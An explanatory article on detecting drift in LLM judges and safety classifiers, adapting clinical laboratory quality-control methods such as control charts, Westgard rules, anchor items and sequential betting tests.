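# Quality control methods for detecting drift in automated model graders

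## Automated graders as measuring instruments, and how they change unnoticed

An automated grader is an AI model that scores or labels the outputs of another AI system. Developers use graders when there is too much text for people to read, and they use the results to help decide which model to release, which requests to block and which incidents to investigate. A grader is a measuring instrument in much the same sense as the machine that measures potassium in a hospital's blood samples. Like that machine, it can start giving wrong results that still look normal. Medical laboratories detect this problem with a set of routine methods called quality control. Whether those methods also work for graders is a fairly new question.

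### What a grader consists of

An LLM judge is a grader that uses a large language model to apply written scoring instructions. Arena-Hard v2.0, a public benchmark of difficult prompts, uses one. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the benchmark on 500 coding and mathematics prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. For each prompt, the judge receives one answer from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model, along with instructions to weigh criteria such as helpfulness, concision and errors. It writes out its reasoning and ends with one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A parser (a short piece of ordinary code) extracts the verdict. The judge then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and the software averages the two verdicts. The overall score ranges from 0 to 100, where 50 means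 the two models are even.

A safety classifier has the narrower job of labeling a text or an action as harmful or acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard its model Claude Fable 5. They are smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. When one flags something, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers very cautious at launch, so they also flagged many harmless questions.

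Yorke lists preference labels (records of which of two answers is better), flags for safety review and release decisions among the things that depend on verdicts like these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company required its Astra model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it internally. To support the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, the card cites a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That comparison is meaningful only if the same grader, in the same state, labelled both models.

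The model is only one part of a grader, and a change to any of these parts can move the scores:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces
- the software and hardware that run ("serve") the model
- the prompt that tells the model what to do
- the rubric, meaning the scoring criteria, which usually sit inside the prompt
- the parser
- the threshold at which a score counts as a pass or a text counts as harmful

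The team that runs a grader normally controls the prompt, rubric, parser and threshold. The weights and serving software often belong to an outside provider, and the team reaches them through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests for a named model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider can change behind that address, including the weights, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves money), caching, the routing of requests between servers, and the hardware. An endpoint can still pass every uptime and speed check after any of these changes.

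### Bias, imprecision and drift

Suppose a team stores a chatbot answer that human experts agreed deserves 70 points out of 100. A stored output with a fixed human label is called an anchor item. In January the team's LLM judge scores the item five times and returns 71, 74, 72, 75 and 73, a mean of 73. The judge's bias, which is the systematic difference between its scores and the reference value, is +3. Its imprecision is the scatter of repeated measurements of the same thing, usually given as a standard deviation (SD), here 1.6 points.

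In June the judge scores the same item again and returns 66, 69, 67, 70 and 68. The mean is now 68, the SD is still 1.6 and the bias is −2. Drift is a change over time in how a grader scores the same thing, whether it comes suddenly or gradually, and this judge has drifted by −5 points. (Machine-learning writers also use "drift" for changes in the incoming data. That is a different problem, and the word does not cover it here.)

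The June scores are closer to the human value than the January scores, but the drift is still harmful because a team comparing its January chatbot with its June chatbot would see a five-point decline that never happened. A team with only one score per date could easily have missed the shift, since 71 was a possible January result and 70 a possible June one. With five scores per date, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a 5-point shift is easy to detect.

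Real judges are noisier than this example might suggest. Yorke ran the default Arena-Hard setup three times on the same day, with a pinned model version and at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. The total score stayed between 52.82 and 54.02, but an average of 21.2% of prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. The switches mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the model under test and 49 towards the baseline. Close calls switched more often, with a rerun changing 43.4% of exact ties but only about 5% of the clearest preferences. Leshin and colleagues attribute this sort of noise to the provider's batch sizes and hardware, which vary with the load from other customers.

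About a fifth of a judge's verdicts can flip without any drift, so one changed verdict on one anchor item is weak evidence of drift. An average over many items is much steadier, but even a one-point change can affect a model's rank when leaderboard scores are close. In Yorke's three runs, the model under test placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

### Four reasons for a moving score

If a grader's weekly average score on live traffic (the outputs it scores in normal use) falls from 82 to 77, somebody has to find out why.

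The graded system may have changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how users of its coding tool complained of worse answers in spring 2026. The company found three causes in the product: a lower default level of reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short. Each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

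The incoming items may have changed instead, for instance because a new group of users arrived with harder questions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) covers 192 real-world shifts between periods, user groups and regions, and reports an average performance loss of 73% even for moderate shifts. The experiment used 81 models trained for the study, so a large commercial system might well lose less.

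A score can also move because the evaluator changed, even when every response stays fixed, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) stress in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The direction of the change is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that a newer judge is harsher and found that it did not hold.

Finally, the human standard may have changed, so that people now want different scores for the same outputs. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more benign uses, and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. From the fallback rate alone, the change could have been mistaken for a decline in users' interest in biology. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns readers not to compare the card's results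 directly with scores from older cards, because policies, graders and datasets all evolve.

These causes call for different responses (fix the product, accept the new mix of questions, repair the grader, relabel the reference items), and the weekly average alone cannot separate them. *MOSS* (2026), a framework that monitors search and recommendation systems with an LLM judge, includes a module for this problem. The module is meant to detect both a provider silently swapping the judge model and gradual changes in upstream data or user behaviour. After each run, it records the judge's name, the mean and median scores and the share of items that triggered an alert, and compares them with two windows of earlier runs. This should catch a shift, but recording the judge's name doesn't help if the model changes under the same name.

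Rescoring stored outputs is more informative because changes in the product or its users don't affect them. If a stored output's score changes by more than the usual noise while its human label stays the same, the grader has changed.

### The same outputs under three judge prompts

Zhu (2026) reports an extreme case in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at ICLR's *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* workshop on monitoring machine-learning models. ChatGPT scored a stored set of outputs from Google's Gemini on a scale with a maximum of 10. The same outputs averaged 0.0 under judge version v0, 8.0 under v1, and 10.0 under v2.

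The three "versions" were three wordings of the judge's prompt. Zhu defines judge-version sensitivity as the shift in scores when the judge prompt changes but the outputs stay the same. Most of the jump seems to come from one criterion, which was whether the output followed the three-section format the task required. The judge marked every output as breaking this format with the v0 prompt, and none with v1 or v2.

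The set contained only eight outputs, so it shows that a prompt edit can completely reverse a result, but not how often this happens. It also raises a doubt about the paper's larger finding, that format failures under a baseline judge rose from 8 of 48 outputs to 34 of 48 when Zhu made the format instructions to the answering models less explicit. If that baseline was v0, as the naming suggests, the later judge prompts would have passed eight of those 34 outputs.

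Yorke's experiment covers nearly 500 prompts, so it gives a better idea of ordinary magnitudes. Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning (which also removed some other instructions) lowered the total by 4.09 points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Telling the judge to put accuracy first lowered the total by only 0.49 points, well within the noise, so a team that watched only the total would not have noticed this edit. Yet 26.9% of prompts changed outcome. Some of those changes came from the judge's usual inconsistency, but the rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns.

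Zhu advises pinning the judge version and never pooling scores from different judge prompts. Teams can easily pin a prompt because they own it, but they rely on the provider to keep the model fixed.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults in the serving infrastructure were responsible, though the problem looked like normal variation at first. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should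 have. The model names that customers called stayed the same throughout. On September 12, several weeks into the incident, Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) why these faults took so long to find. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports hard to interpret together. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some users therefore had problems for days while others noticed nothing.

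The postmortem does not discuss graders, but an LLM judge built on Sonnet 4 would have used the same servers. A partial fault like this is hard to see in an average. If 16% of scores each fall by 10 points out of 100, the mean falls by only 1.6 points, which many teams would attribute to noise. Sticky routing makes the fault even harder to detect, because a team's anchor items could keep reaching a healthy server while its live traffic went to a broken one.

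A 2023 study found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted substantially over several months, but it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. More recent work has looked for silent changes by monitoring endpoints that keep one name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values vary from request to request, so the researchers averaged them over windows of 24 requests, compared adjacent windows, and flagged a change only when the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running mean.

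Even with that strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied a lot between providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none in 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, though that is still compatible with a change every two or three years on each. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The researchers had no ground truth to check these results against. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, but one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

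Later studies have confirmed some detected changes with information from providers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one ranks first. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of the eight, the provider Together AI had recorded in its public changelog that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different model with 14 billion. Leshin and colleagues, who compare samples of whole responses to a fixed set of prompts, detected a change at Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

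Monitoring of this kind is cheap, and the method with near-tied prompts would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year with hourly checks. But it doesn't show everything a grader's owner needs to know. The detectors can pick up a single step of further training, which might not change any grades, and an alarm doesn't indicate whether scores rose, fell or stayed the same. The detectors also can't detect edits to the team's own parser or threshold.

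*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked whether its judges changed during data collection, because some vendors' model names are aliases that can point to a new model at any time. Every judge scored the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. The only alarm came from a judge that its provider had withdrawn and that refused all 12 requests, so the study doesn't show whether the check can detect a silent change in scoring.

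### The layers of laboratory quality control

Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation has little metrology, the science of measurement. Medical laboratories apply it in several layers. Staff regularly measure control samples, which are stable materials with a known expected value, and plot the results on control charts. Before relying on a new reagent lot (one manufactured batch of the chemicals an analyser uses), they check it against the old lot. In patient-based quality control, they monitor the averages or proportions of real patients' results for signs of instrument error. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. For automated graders, anchor items correspond to control samples and live traffic to patient samples. A new judge model or prompt is roughly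 equivalent to a new reagent lot, and proficiency testing would mean several teams' graders scoring one shared set of outputs.

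## Control samples and control charts in a clinical laboratory

Shengzhou People's Hospital in China runs 18 routine blood tests, including potassium, cholesterol and creatinine, on a Hitachi 7600 analyser. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published six months of the machine's quality control data in *Practical application of Westgard Sigma rules with run size*. Each batch contains fewer than 400 patient samples, and staff measure two control samples of different concentrations with it. If the analyser returns the expected values for the controls, staff can release the patients' results.

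### Setting the limits

Before using a new control sample, staff have to find out what values a properly working analyser gives for it. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, recommend at least 20 measurements on different days, from which the laboratory calculates a mean and an SD. Calibration, temperature and staff vary from day to day, so 20 measurements in one afternoon would miss most of that variation and give an SD that is too small.

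Suppose the potassium control has a mean of 4.00 millimoles per litre. The imprecision for one potassium control on the Shengzhou analyser was about 1% of the mean, which would give a standard deviation of 0.04 millimoles per litre.

Manufacturers print expected values on the packaging of control samples. James Westgard, the American clinical chemist whose rules most laboratories know, warns in *Internal quality control* (2003) against basing control limits on these values. They include differences between laboratories, which can be many times larger than the scatter within one laboratory, so the limits would be far too wide to detect problems.

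Even a laboratory's own 20 measurements give only a rough SD. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, so limits drawn at 3 estimated SDs could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 true SDs from the mean. This is why Westgard passes on the standard advice to keep updating the SD until it covers at least 100 measurements. Updating the mean is riskier, because when laboratories recalculate it after every run, as some do, the centre of the chart slowly follows any drift that the chart is supposed to reveal.

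The control chart has days along the horizontal axis and control results up the vertical axis, with horizontal lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SDs on either side. For the potassium control, the 2 SD lines are at 3.92 and 4.08 and the 3 SD lines are at 3.88 and 4.12. Each morning's result adds a point.

Laboratories call this a Levey–Jennings chart, after the two pathologists who brought industrial control charts into medicine in 1950. Westgard (2011), in *Historical Perspective on Laboratory QC*, points out that the name is slightly wrong. Levey and Jennings measured patient samples in duplicate, so their averages changed with each patient. In 1952 Henry and Segalove replaced these with a stable pool and plotted single measurements of it, as laboratories do today.

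### False alarms and missed shifts

Control limits set at 2 SD from the mean cause false alarms, and the chance of one rises with the number of controls in a run. For normally distributed results, 95.45% of values from a healthy analyser fall within 2 SD of the mean, so a single control falls outside these limits in 4.55% of healthy runs. With two controls, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.9545², or 8.9%. With three it is 13.0%.

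False alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows. The Shengzhou analyser produces 36 control values in a full check (18 tests, two controls each). If the errors are independent, at least one value will fall outside 2 SD limits on about 81% of mornings when nothing is wrong. Westgard recalls that laboratories with the large multi-test analysers of the 1960s and 1970s often had to repeat at least one test in the panel for this reason.

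Limits at 3 SD nearly eliminate false alarms, since only one control value in 370 falls outside them when nothing is wrong. But they also often miss real faults. If a fault raises all results by 2 SD, the upper limit is still 1 SD above the new mean, and only 16% of control values exceed it. After a 1 SD shift, the limit is 2 SD above the new mean, and about 2% of values exceed it. At one control value per day, a 1 SD shift would take 44 days to detect on average.

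In *Westgard Rules*, Westgard addresses this trade-off by combining several rules that each give few false alarms. In the notation, the first number or letter describes the pattern and the rest gives the limit. The percentages below are calculated from the normal distribution for the smallest set of values that can trigger each rule.

| Rule | Alarm condition | No fault | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift |
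|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | one value beyond 2 SD | 4.6% | 16% | 50% |
| 1_3s | one value beyond 3 SD | 0.3% | 2% | 16% |
| 2_2s | two in a row beyond the same 2 SD limit | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |
| R_4s | in one run, one value above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4_1s | four in a row beyond the same 1 SD limit | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
| 10_x | ten in a row on the same side of the mean | 0.2% | 18% | 79% |

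The rule that was broken can give a technician a hint about the cause. The 2_2s, 4_1s and 10_x rules detect systematic shifts, and the ones that need more values respond to smaller shifts. R_4s detects increased scatter. A shift almost never triggers it, because a shift moves both values in the same direction. If the analyser's SD doubles, however, the rule fires in about 5% of pairs. Staff should apply R_4s only within a run, since a change in the mean between two runs could produce the same gap. The 1_3s rule responds to both shifts and increased scatter.

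In the original paper-and-pencil version, 1_2s is only a warning to check the other rules, but software can apply the rejection rules directly. Westgard's target for the whole set is to detect at least 90% of medically important errors while rejecting at most 5% of good runs.

### Catching small drifts

A moving average of control values detects small shifts better than single values do, but it responds more slowly to large ones. The mean of nine values has a third of the SD of a single value, so 3 SD limits for that mean lie only one single-value SD from the centre. Once a 1 SD shift has lasted nine runs, the moving average is over its limit half the time, compared with 2% for single values. However, a sudden 3 SD jump has to persist for about three runs before it brings the nine-value average to its limit, while a single value has an even chance of exceeding the ordinary 3 SD limit on the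 first run.

A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, adds up deviations instead of averaging them. *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry* (Westgard, Groth and colleagues, 1977) gives an example with a mean of 100 and an SD of 5. The sum starts when a value falls below 95 or rises above 105, and each later value adds its difference from that limit. Summing ends if the total changes sign. If the total passes 13.5 in either direction, staff stop the analyser.

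In their data, values of 108, 109 and 106 bring the sum to 8, and then a 96 resets it to zero. Three values later, a run of 89, 92, 92, 94 and 93 takes the sum to −15, and the chart alarms at the 14th value. None of the 14 values was outside 3 SD. The 4_1s rule would have alarmed at the 13th, so the multirule approach is a serious alternative here. In computer simulations, adding a cusum to a 3 SD chart roughly doubled the chance of detecting a 1 SD shift or a gradual drift of the same size, and slightly increased false alarms.

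### How much error matters, and how often to check

None of these limits depends on what the test is for. A very precise analyser can drift by 3 SD without affecting any patient, and an imprecise one can do harm while staying within its limits. The sigma metric brings in the medical requirement:

sigma = (allowable total error − bias) ÷ imprecision

with all three as percentages. Westgard works through a cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10%, a bias of 1% and an imprecision of 2%, which gives a sigma of 4.5. Subtracting 1.65 gives the shift, in SDs, that would push 5% of patient results beyond the allowable error. Here that is 2.85 SD. To catch such a shift 90% of the time, the laboratory needs four control measurements per run, with either 2.5 SD limits or a multirule.

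The Shengzhou tests vary widely on this scale. Uric acid had a sigma of at least 10.8, so only a very large shift would matter, and a simple 3 SD rule would catch it. Peng and colleagues assigned it two control measurements per 1,000 patient samples. Chloride had a sigma of about 1 because its bias was 3% and its allowable error was only 4%. They assigned it the full set of rules and four control measurements per 45 patient samples. But stricter checking doesn't make a test more accurate, and chloride mainly needed its bias fixed.

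The weak point in calculating sigma is the allowable error. Gruber and colleagues note that it has no generally accepted values and that each laboratory director has to choose them. Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, warn that this choice can change the sigma considerably.

Laboratories also differ in how often they run controls. In the United States, two control levels per day became the usual minimum. *Improving quality control for in-clinic hematology analyzers* (Michael, Nabity and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of large academic medical centres in which the interval between controls ranged from two to 24 hours, with no systematic approach. The French recommendations by Giannoli and colleagues add controls around events that could disturb the analyser, such as calibration, maintenance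 and a new reagent lot. This seems sensible, since many faults arise at those points. Critics of the whole system object to its cost. According to figures that Gruber and colleagues quote, controls can make up as much as 35% of all measurements, while fewer than 1% of runs fail.

### After a failed control

When a rejection rule fires, staff stop releasing patient results. Westgard calls it "wasteful and wrong" to then measure the same control again and carry on if it passes. After a 2 SD shift, half of all control values still fall within 2 SD limits, so at least one of two repeats will pass 75% of the time even though the analyser is faulty.

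Gruber and colleagues recommend measuring a fresh vial of the control instead, in case the old one has evaporated or spoiled. If the fresh vial fails too, the fault is in the measurement, and staff look for the cause. A new calibration or reagent pack often solves the problem. Staff then run the controls again before restarting.

Some patients may already have received wrong results, so staff re-test stored samples on the repaired analyser in batches of ten, working backwards from the failure. They stop at the first batch in which no result needs correcting, which roughly marks when the fault began.

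All of this assumes that control samples react to a fault the same way patients' samples do. Manufacturers process control materials to make them last, and Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that a control can look fine while patients' results are badly biased.

### The same chart for an LLM judge

Suppose an LLM judge re-scores 200 anchor items as pass or fail every day and agrees with the human labels on 88% of them on average. To set 3 SD limits for the daily agreement rate, the team needs the SD of that rate.

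The SD should include only the judge's re-scoring noise, because the anchor items stay the same. The usual binomial formula for a percentage, √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200), gives 2.3 points, but that is the scatter the team would see if it drew 200 new items each day and some days brought harder ones. For fixed items, the variance of the number of agreements is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the 200 items, where pᵢ is the probability that the judge agrees with the label on item i. An item adds nothing if it always gets the same verdict, even a wrong one, and adds the maximum of 0.25 if the judge is equally likely to agree or disagree with the label.

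If a grader has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of 20 items, and is always right on 166 others and always wrong on the remaining 14, it will average 176 agreements out of 200, or 88%. The SD is √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 items, or 1.1 percentage points.

Suppose the judge gets worse and its agreement falls by 3 points, to 85%. With the right SD, the lower limit is 84.6%, and the daily value drops below it in about 38% of runs, so the team would notice within three days on average. With the binomial SD, the lower limit is 81.1%. A team that believed the scatter was 2.3 points would expect to catch the fall in about 5% of runs. But the real scatter is only 1.1 points, so values rarely stray that far from 85%, and the alarm would go off in about 0.02% of runs.

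The 20 coin-flips are an assumption, and real judges vary a lot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The pairs did fall into two groups. The judges departed from their usual verdict an average of 2.9% of the time on 14 pairs and 23.6% of the time on the other 15. By a rough calculation, 200 anchor items with that mix would give an SD of up to 2.3 points, which matches the binomial figure only by coincidence. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on an ordinary anchor set should vary less.

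*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, comes closer to the worked example. GPT-4o mini scored the same 200 instances per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. Those intervals probably describe the mean of the ten runs, in which case a single run has an SD of about 0.6 to 1.5 points out of 100.

No formula can replace measuring the SD, and the laboratory method works well for that. During a period when it believes the judge is stable, the team re-scores the whole set on at least 20 different days and takes the SD of the daily totals. Repeats within an hour could understate the noise because they miss day-to-day variation, as 20 potassium measurements in one afternoon would.

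It is also easier to repeat a measurement with a judge than with an analyser. If the team scores the anchor set four times a day and charts the average, the SD in the example halves to 0.56 points, and the chart detects the 3-point fall on 99% of days. This assumes that the four runs vary independently, because averaging doesn't remove noise that affects a whole day. A daily chart with 3 SD limits will still give a false alarm about once a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses sequential tests on anchor items to control the risk of false alarms over the whole monitoring period.

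A team using a model grader can respond to an alarm as a clinical laboratory does, with two differences. The team can re-score months of live traffic, because stored outputs don't spoil as blood does. But it needs a working judge to do so, and the old judge may no longer exist if a provider has replaced the model behind an endpoint.

The batches of ten are also too small to detect some faults reliably. In Anthropic's 2025 serving incident, one fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A batch of ten scores from that hour would have a 17% chance of containing no affected score, so a team that stopped at the first clean batch could easily stop too soon. With batches of 30, the chance would be about 0.5%.

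### Judges that hardly vary

Some judges have almost no re-scoring noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the re-scoring variance, depending on the judge, and one judge was deterministic at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature barely changed how harshly the judges scored, so it looks like an easy way to tighten the control limits.

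Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always work, since one of Yagubyan's two judges still departed from its usual verdict 7.9% of the time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix by the company Thinking Machines Lab for the noise that varying batch sizes cause on the provider's servers. The fix produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%.

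A judge like that has an SD of zero, so its control limits coincide. Any changed verdict is then proof that something changed, but the change may be trivial. The team therefore needs a second limit based on how much error it can tolerate, which the sigma metric calls the allowable error. The team could reasonably treat any changed verdict as a warning, like a 1_2s violation, and stop using the scores only when agreement has moved by more than the tolerable amount.

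*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production judge with roughly this kind of limit. Each week human raters relabel about 300 recently generated explanations, and the judge must score no more than 2 SD below the average rater, where the SD measures disagreement among the raters. This tests whether the judge is still about as good as a person. A judge that starts well above the raters could get a lot worse before reaching the limit, so the limit can't replace a control chart. When the judge fails, the team re-tunes it, reviews the new rubric by hand and keeps the old one as a fallback.

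A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* found its judges "precise about scores that are wrong", with each judge erring in its own direction. Only comparison with the human labels reveals this error, because a judge can repeat the same wrong score.

The choice of anchor items matters more when the judge hardly varies. Laboratories try to have at least one control near the concentration at which doctors change their decision, and the theory behind Chauvin and colleagues' near-tied prompts supports doing the same with judges. As the temperature approaches zero, an input with one clear top answer becomes almost useless for detecting small changes in a model, because the same answer keeps winning, while the detectable signal from an input with an exact tie at the top grows without limit. An anchor set of obvious passes and obvious fails would therefore produce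 a flat chart and miss most small drifts.

Borderline items produce most of the noise, and a team that replaces its judge has to look for new ones. Chauvin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the inputs that were borderline for one model and those that were borderline for another.

A simple remedy for the noise is to chart the stable and borderline items separately. In the 200-item example, suppose the 3-point fall came from six stable items that switched from right to wrong. The pooled chart detects this in about 38% of runs. A chart of only the 180 stable items has no noise, so it shows the change on the first day. In practice, stable items occasionally change too, so the gain would be smaller, but probably still large.

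Safety classifiers often return a numerical score that the team compares with a threshold, so it makes sense to chart the average score as well as the labels. If the threshold is 0.5 and a harmful text's score falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the label stays the same even though the margin above the threshold has shrunk by three quarters.

### Charting false passes and false fails

An agreement rate can stay flat while the judge changes a lot. Suppose 100 of the 200 anchor items deserve a pass and 100 deserve a fail, and the judge makes 12 false passes and 12 false fails. If it then becomes more lenient and makes 20 false passes and 4 false fails, agreement is still 88%, but the share of bad outputs it passes has risen from 12% to 20%.

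Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found lopsided errors of this sort when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-element checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the elements overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors made answers look better than they were.

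The same experiment gives a reason not to chart a reliability coefficient, even though such coefficients need no human labels. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common coefficient that measures how consistently the checklist elements rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only the design of the test set moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

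Because an anchor set is fixed, any movement in the coefficient must come from the judge. But a judge could get worse without moving the coefficient, if its new errors cluster within certain questions and answers. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the judge's measured rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's real errors were clustered in this way, which brought KR-20 back up to 0.522.

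Using two charts roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, but with 3 SD limits it is still only about 0.5% per run. Having enough items of each kind is harder. If only 20 of the 200 anchor items are harmful texts, each one missed raises the false-pass rate by 5 percentage points. Harmful texts are usually rare in live traffic, so an anchor set for a safety classifier should contain a much larger share of them than the traffic does.

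## A 2026 experiment with anchor items: has the product changed, or the grader?

When the average score from an LLM judge falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A team that guesses wrong will either roll back a product that was fine or ignore a real decline. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) tests a monitor designed to distinguish the two cases automatically. The monitor scores live traffic as usual, regularly re-scores anchor items, and returns one of three verdicts: "none", "system" (the product got worse) or "judge".

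### Why only the judge can move the anchors

The main part of Li's monitor runs on live traffic. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample, which the monitor uses to correct the cheap judge's bias. The monitor tracks each scoring criterion separately for each topic and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that an average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The split by topic matters because an overall average can hide a decline in one topic. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline in a single topic, even with 30% of items going to the strong judge.

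All of this assumes that the strong judge is stable. If it becomes harsher, the main monitor can show a decline even though the product hasn't changed.

The second part of the monitor checks the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 outputs with human labels to serve as anchors. After every fifth live item, the strong judge scores one anchor, chosen at random. Because the anchor texts and labels are frozen, neither the product nor its users can affect the result. A shift larger than chance allows therefore means that something in the grader has changed.

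Although a shift in anchor scores indicates that the judge has changed, steady scores don't prove that it hasn't, since a change might affect only kinds of text that the anchor set lacks.

### The trouble with checking after every item

A team that wants to catch drift early will check the anchor scores often, but ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, and each further check raises the overall chance.

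Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows what happens when researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data from a trial of two equally good treatments. The chance of at least one "significant" difference is 19% with ten tests, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000, and it reaches 100% if the testing never stops. Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, roughly 1% for ten tests. The researchers have to decide in advance how many times they will test, which is awkward for a grader that will run until somebody replaces it.

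People in many other fields also check results early. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) addresses the same problem in A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product. The problem arises there because staff can watch the results on a dashboard all day.

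### Betting that the judge has changed

Li uses a test that stays valid however often the team checks the results. Statisticians explain it by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has changed. The bets are fair if the judge is the same as before, so if the gambler gets rich, that is evidence of a change.

The calculation starts with the gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

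g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, and a lower value means the judge is harsher. The baseline is the average of g over all the anchors when the original judge scores them. After each new anchor score, the test computes an e-value, which is the factor by which the gambler's money grows or shrinks:

e = 1 + λ · s · (baseline − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and s is its direction. With s = +1 the gambler makes money when the judge gets harsher, and with s = −1 when it gets more lenient. The gambler's wealth is the product of all the e-values so far.

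For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5 and λ is 1. If a human gave an answer 0.75 and the judge now gives it 0.50, g is 0.375. The bet on a harsher judge multiplies its gambler's wealth by 1.125, while the bet on a more lenient judge multiplies its gambler's wealth by 0.875. If every anchor score were like this, the gambler betting on a harsher judge would have 100 units after 40 scores. Real scores vary, so the wealth rises and falls.

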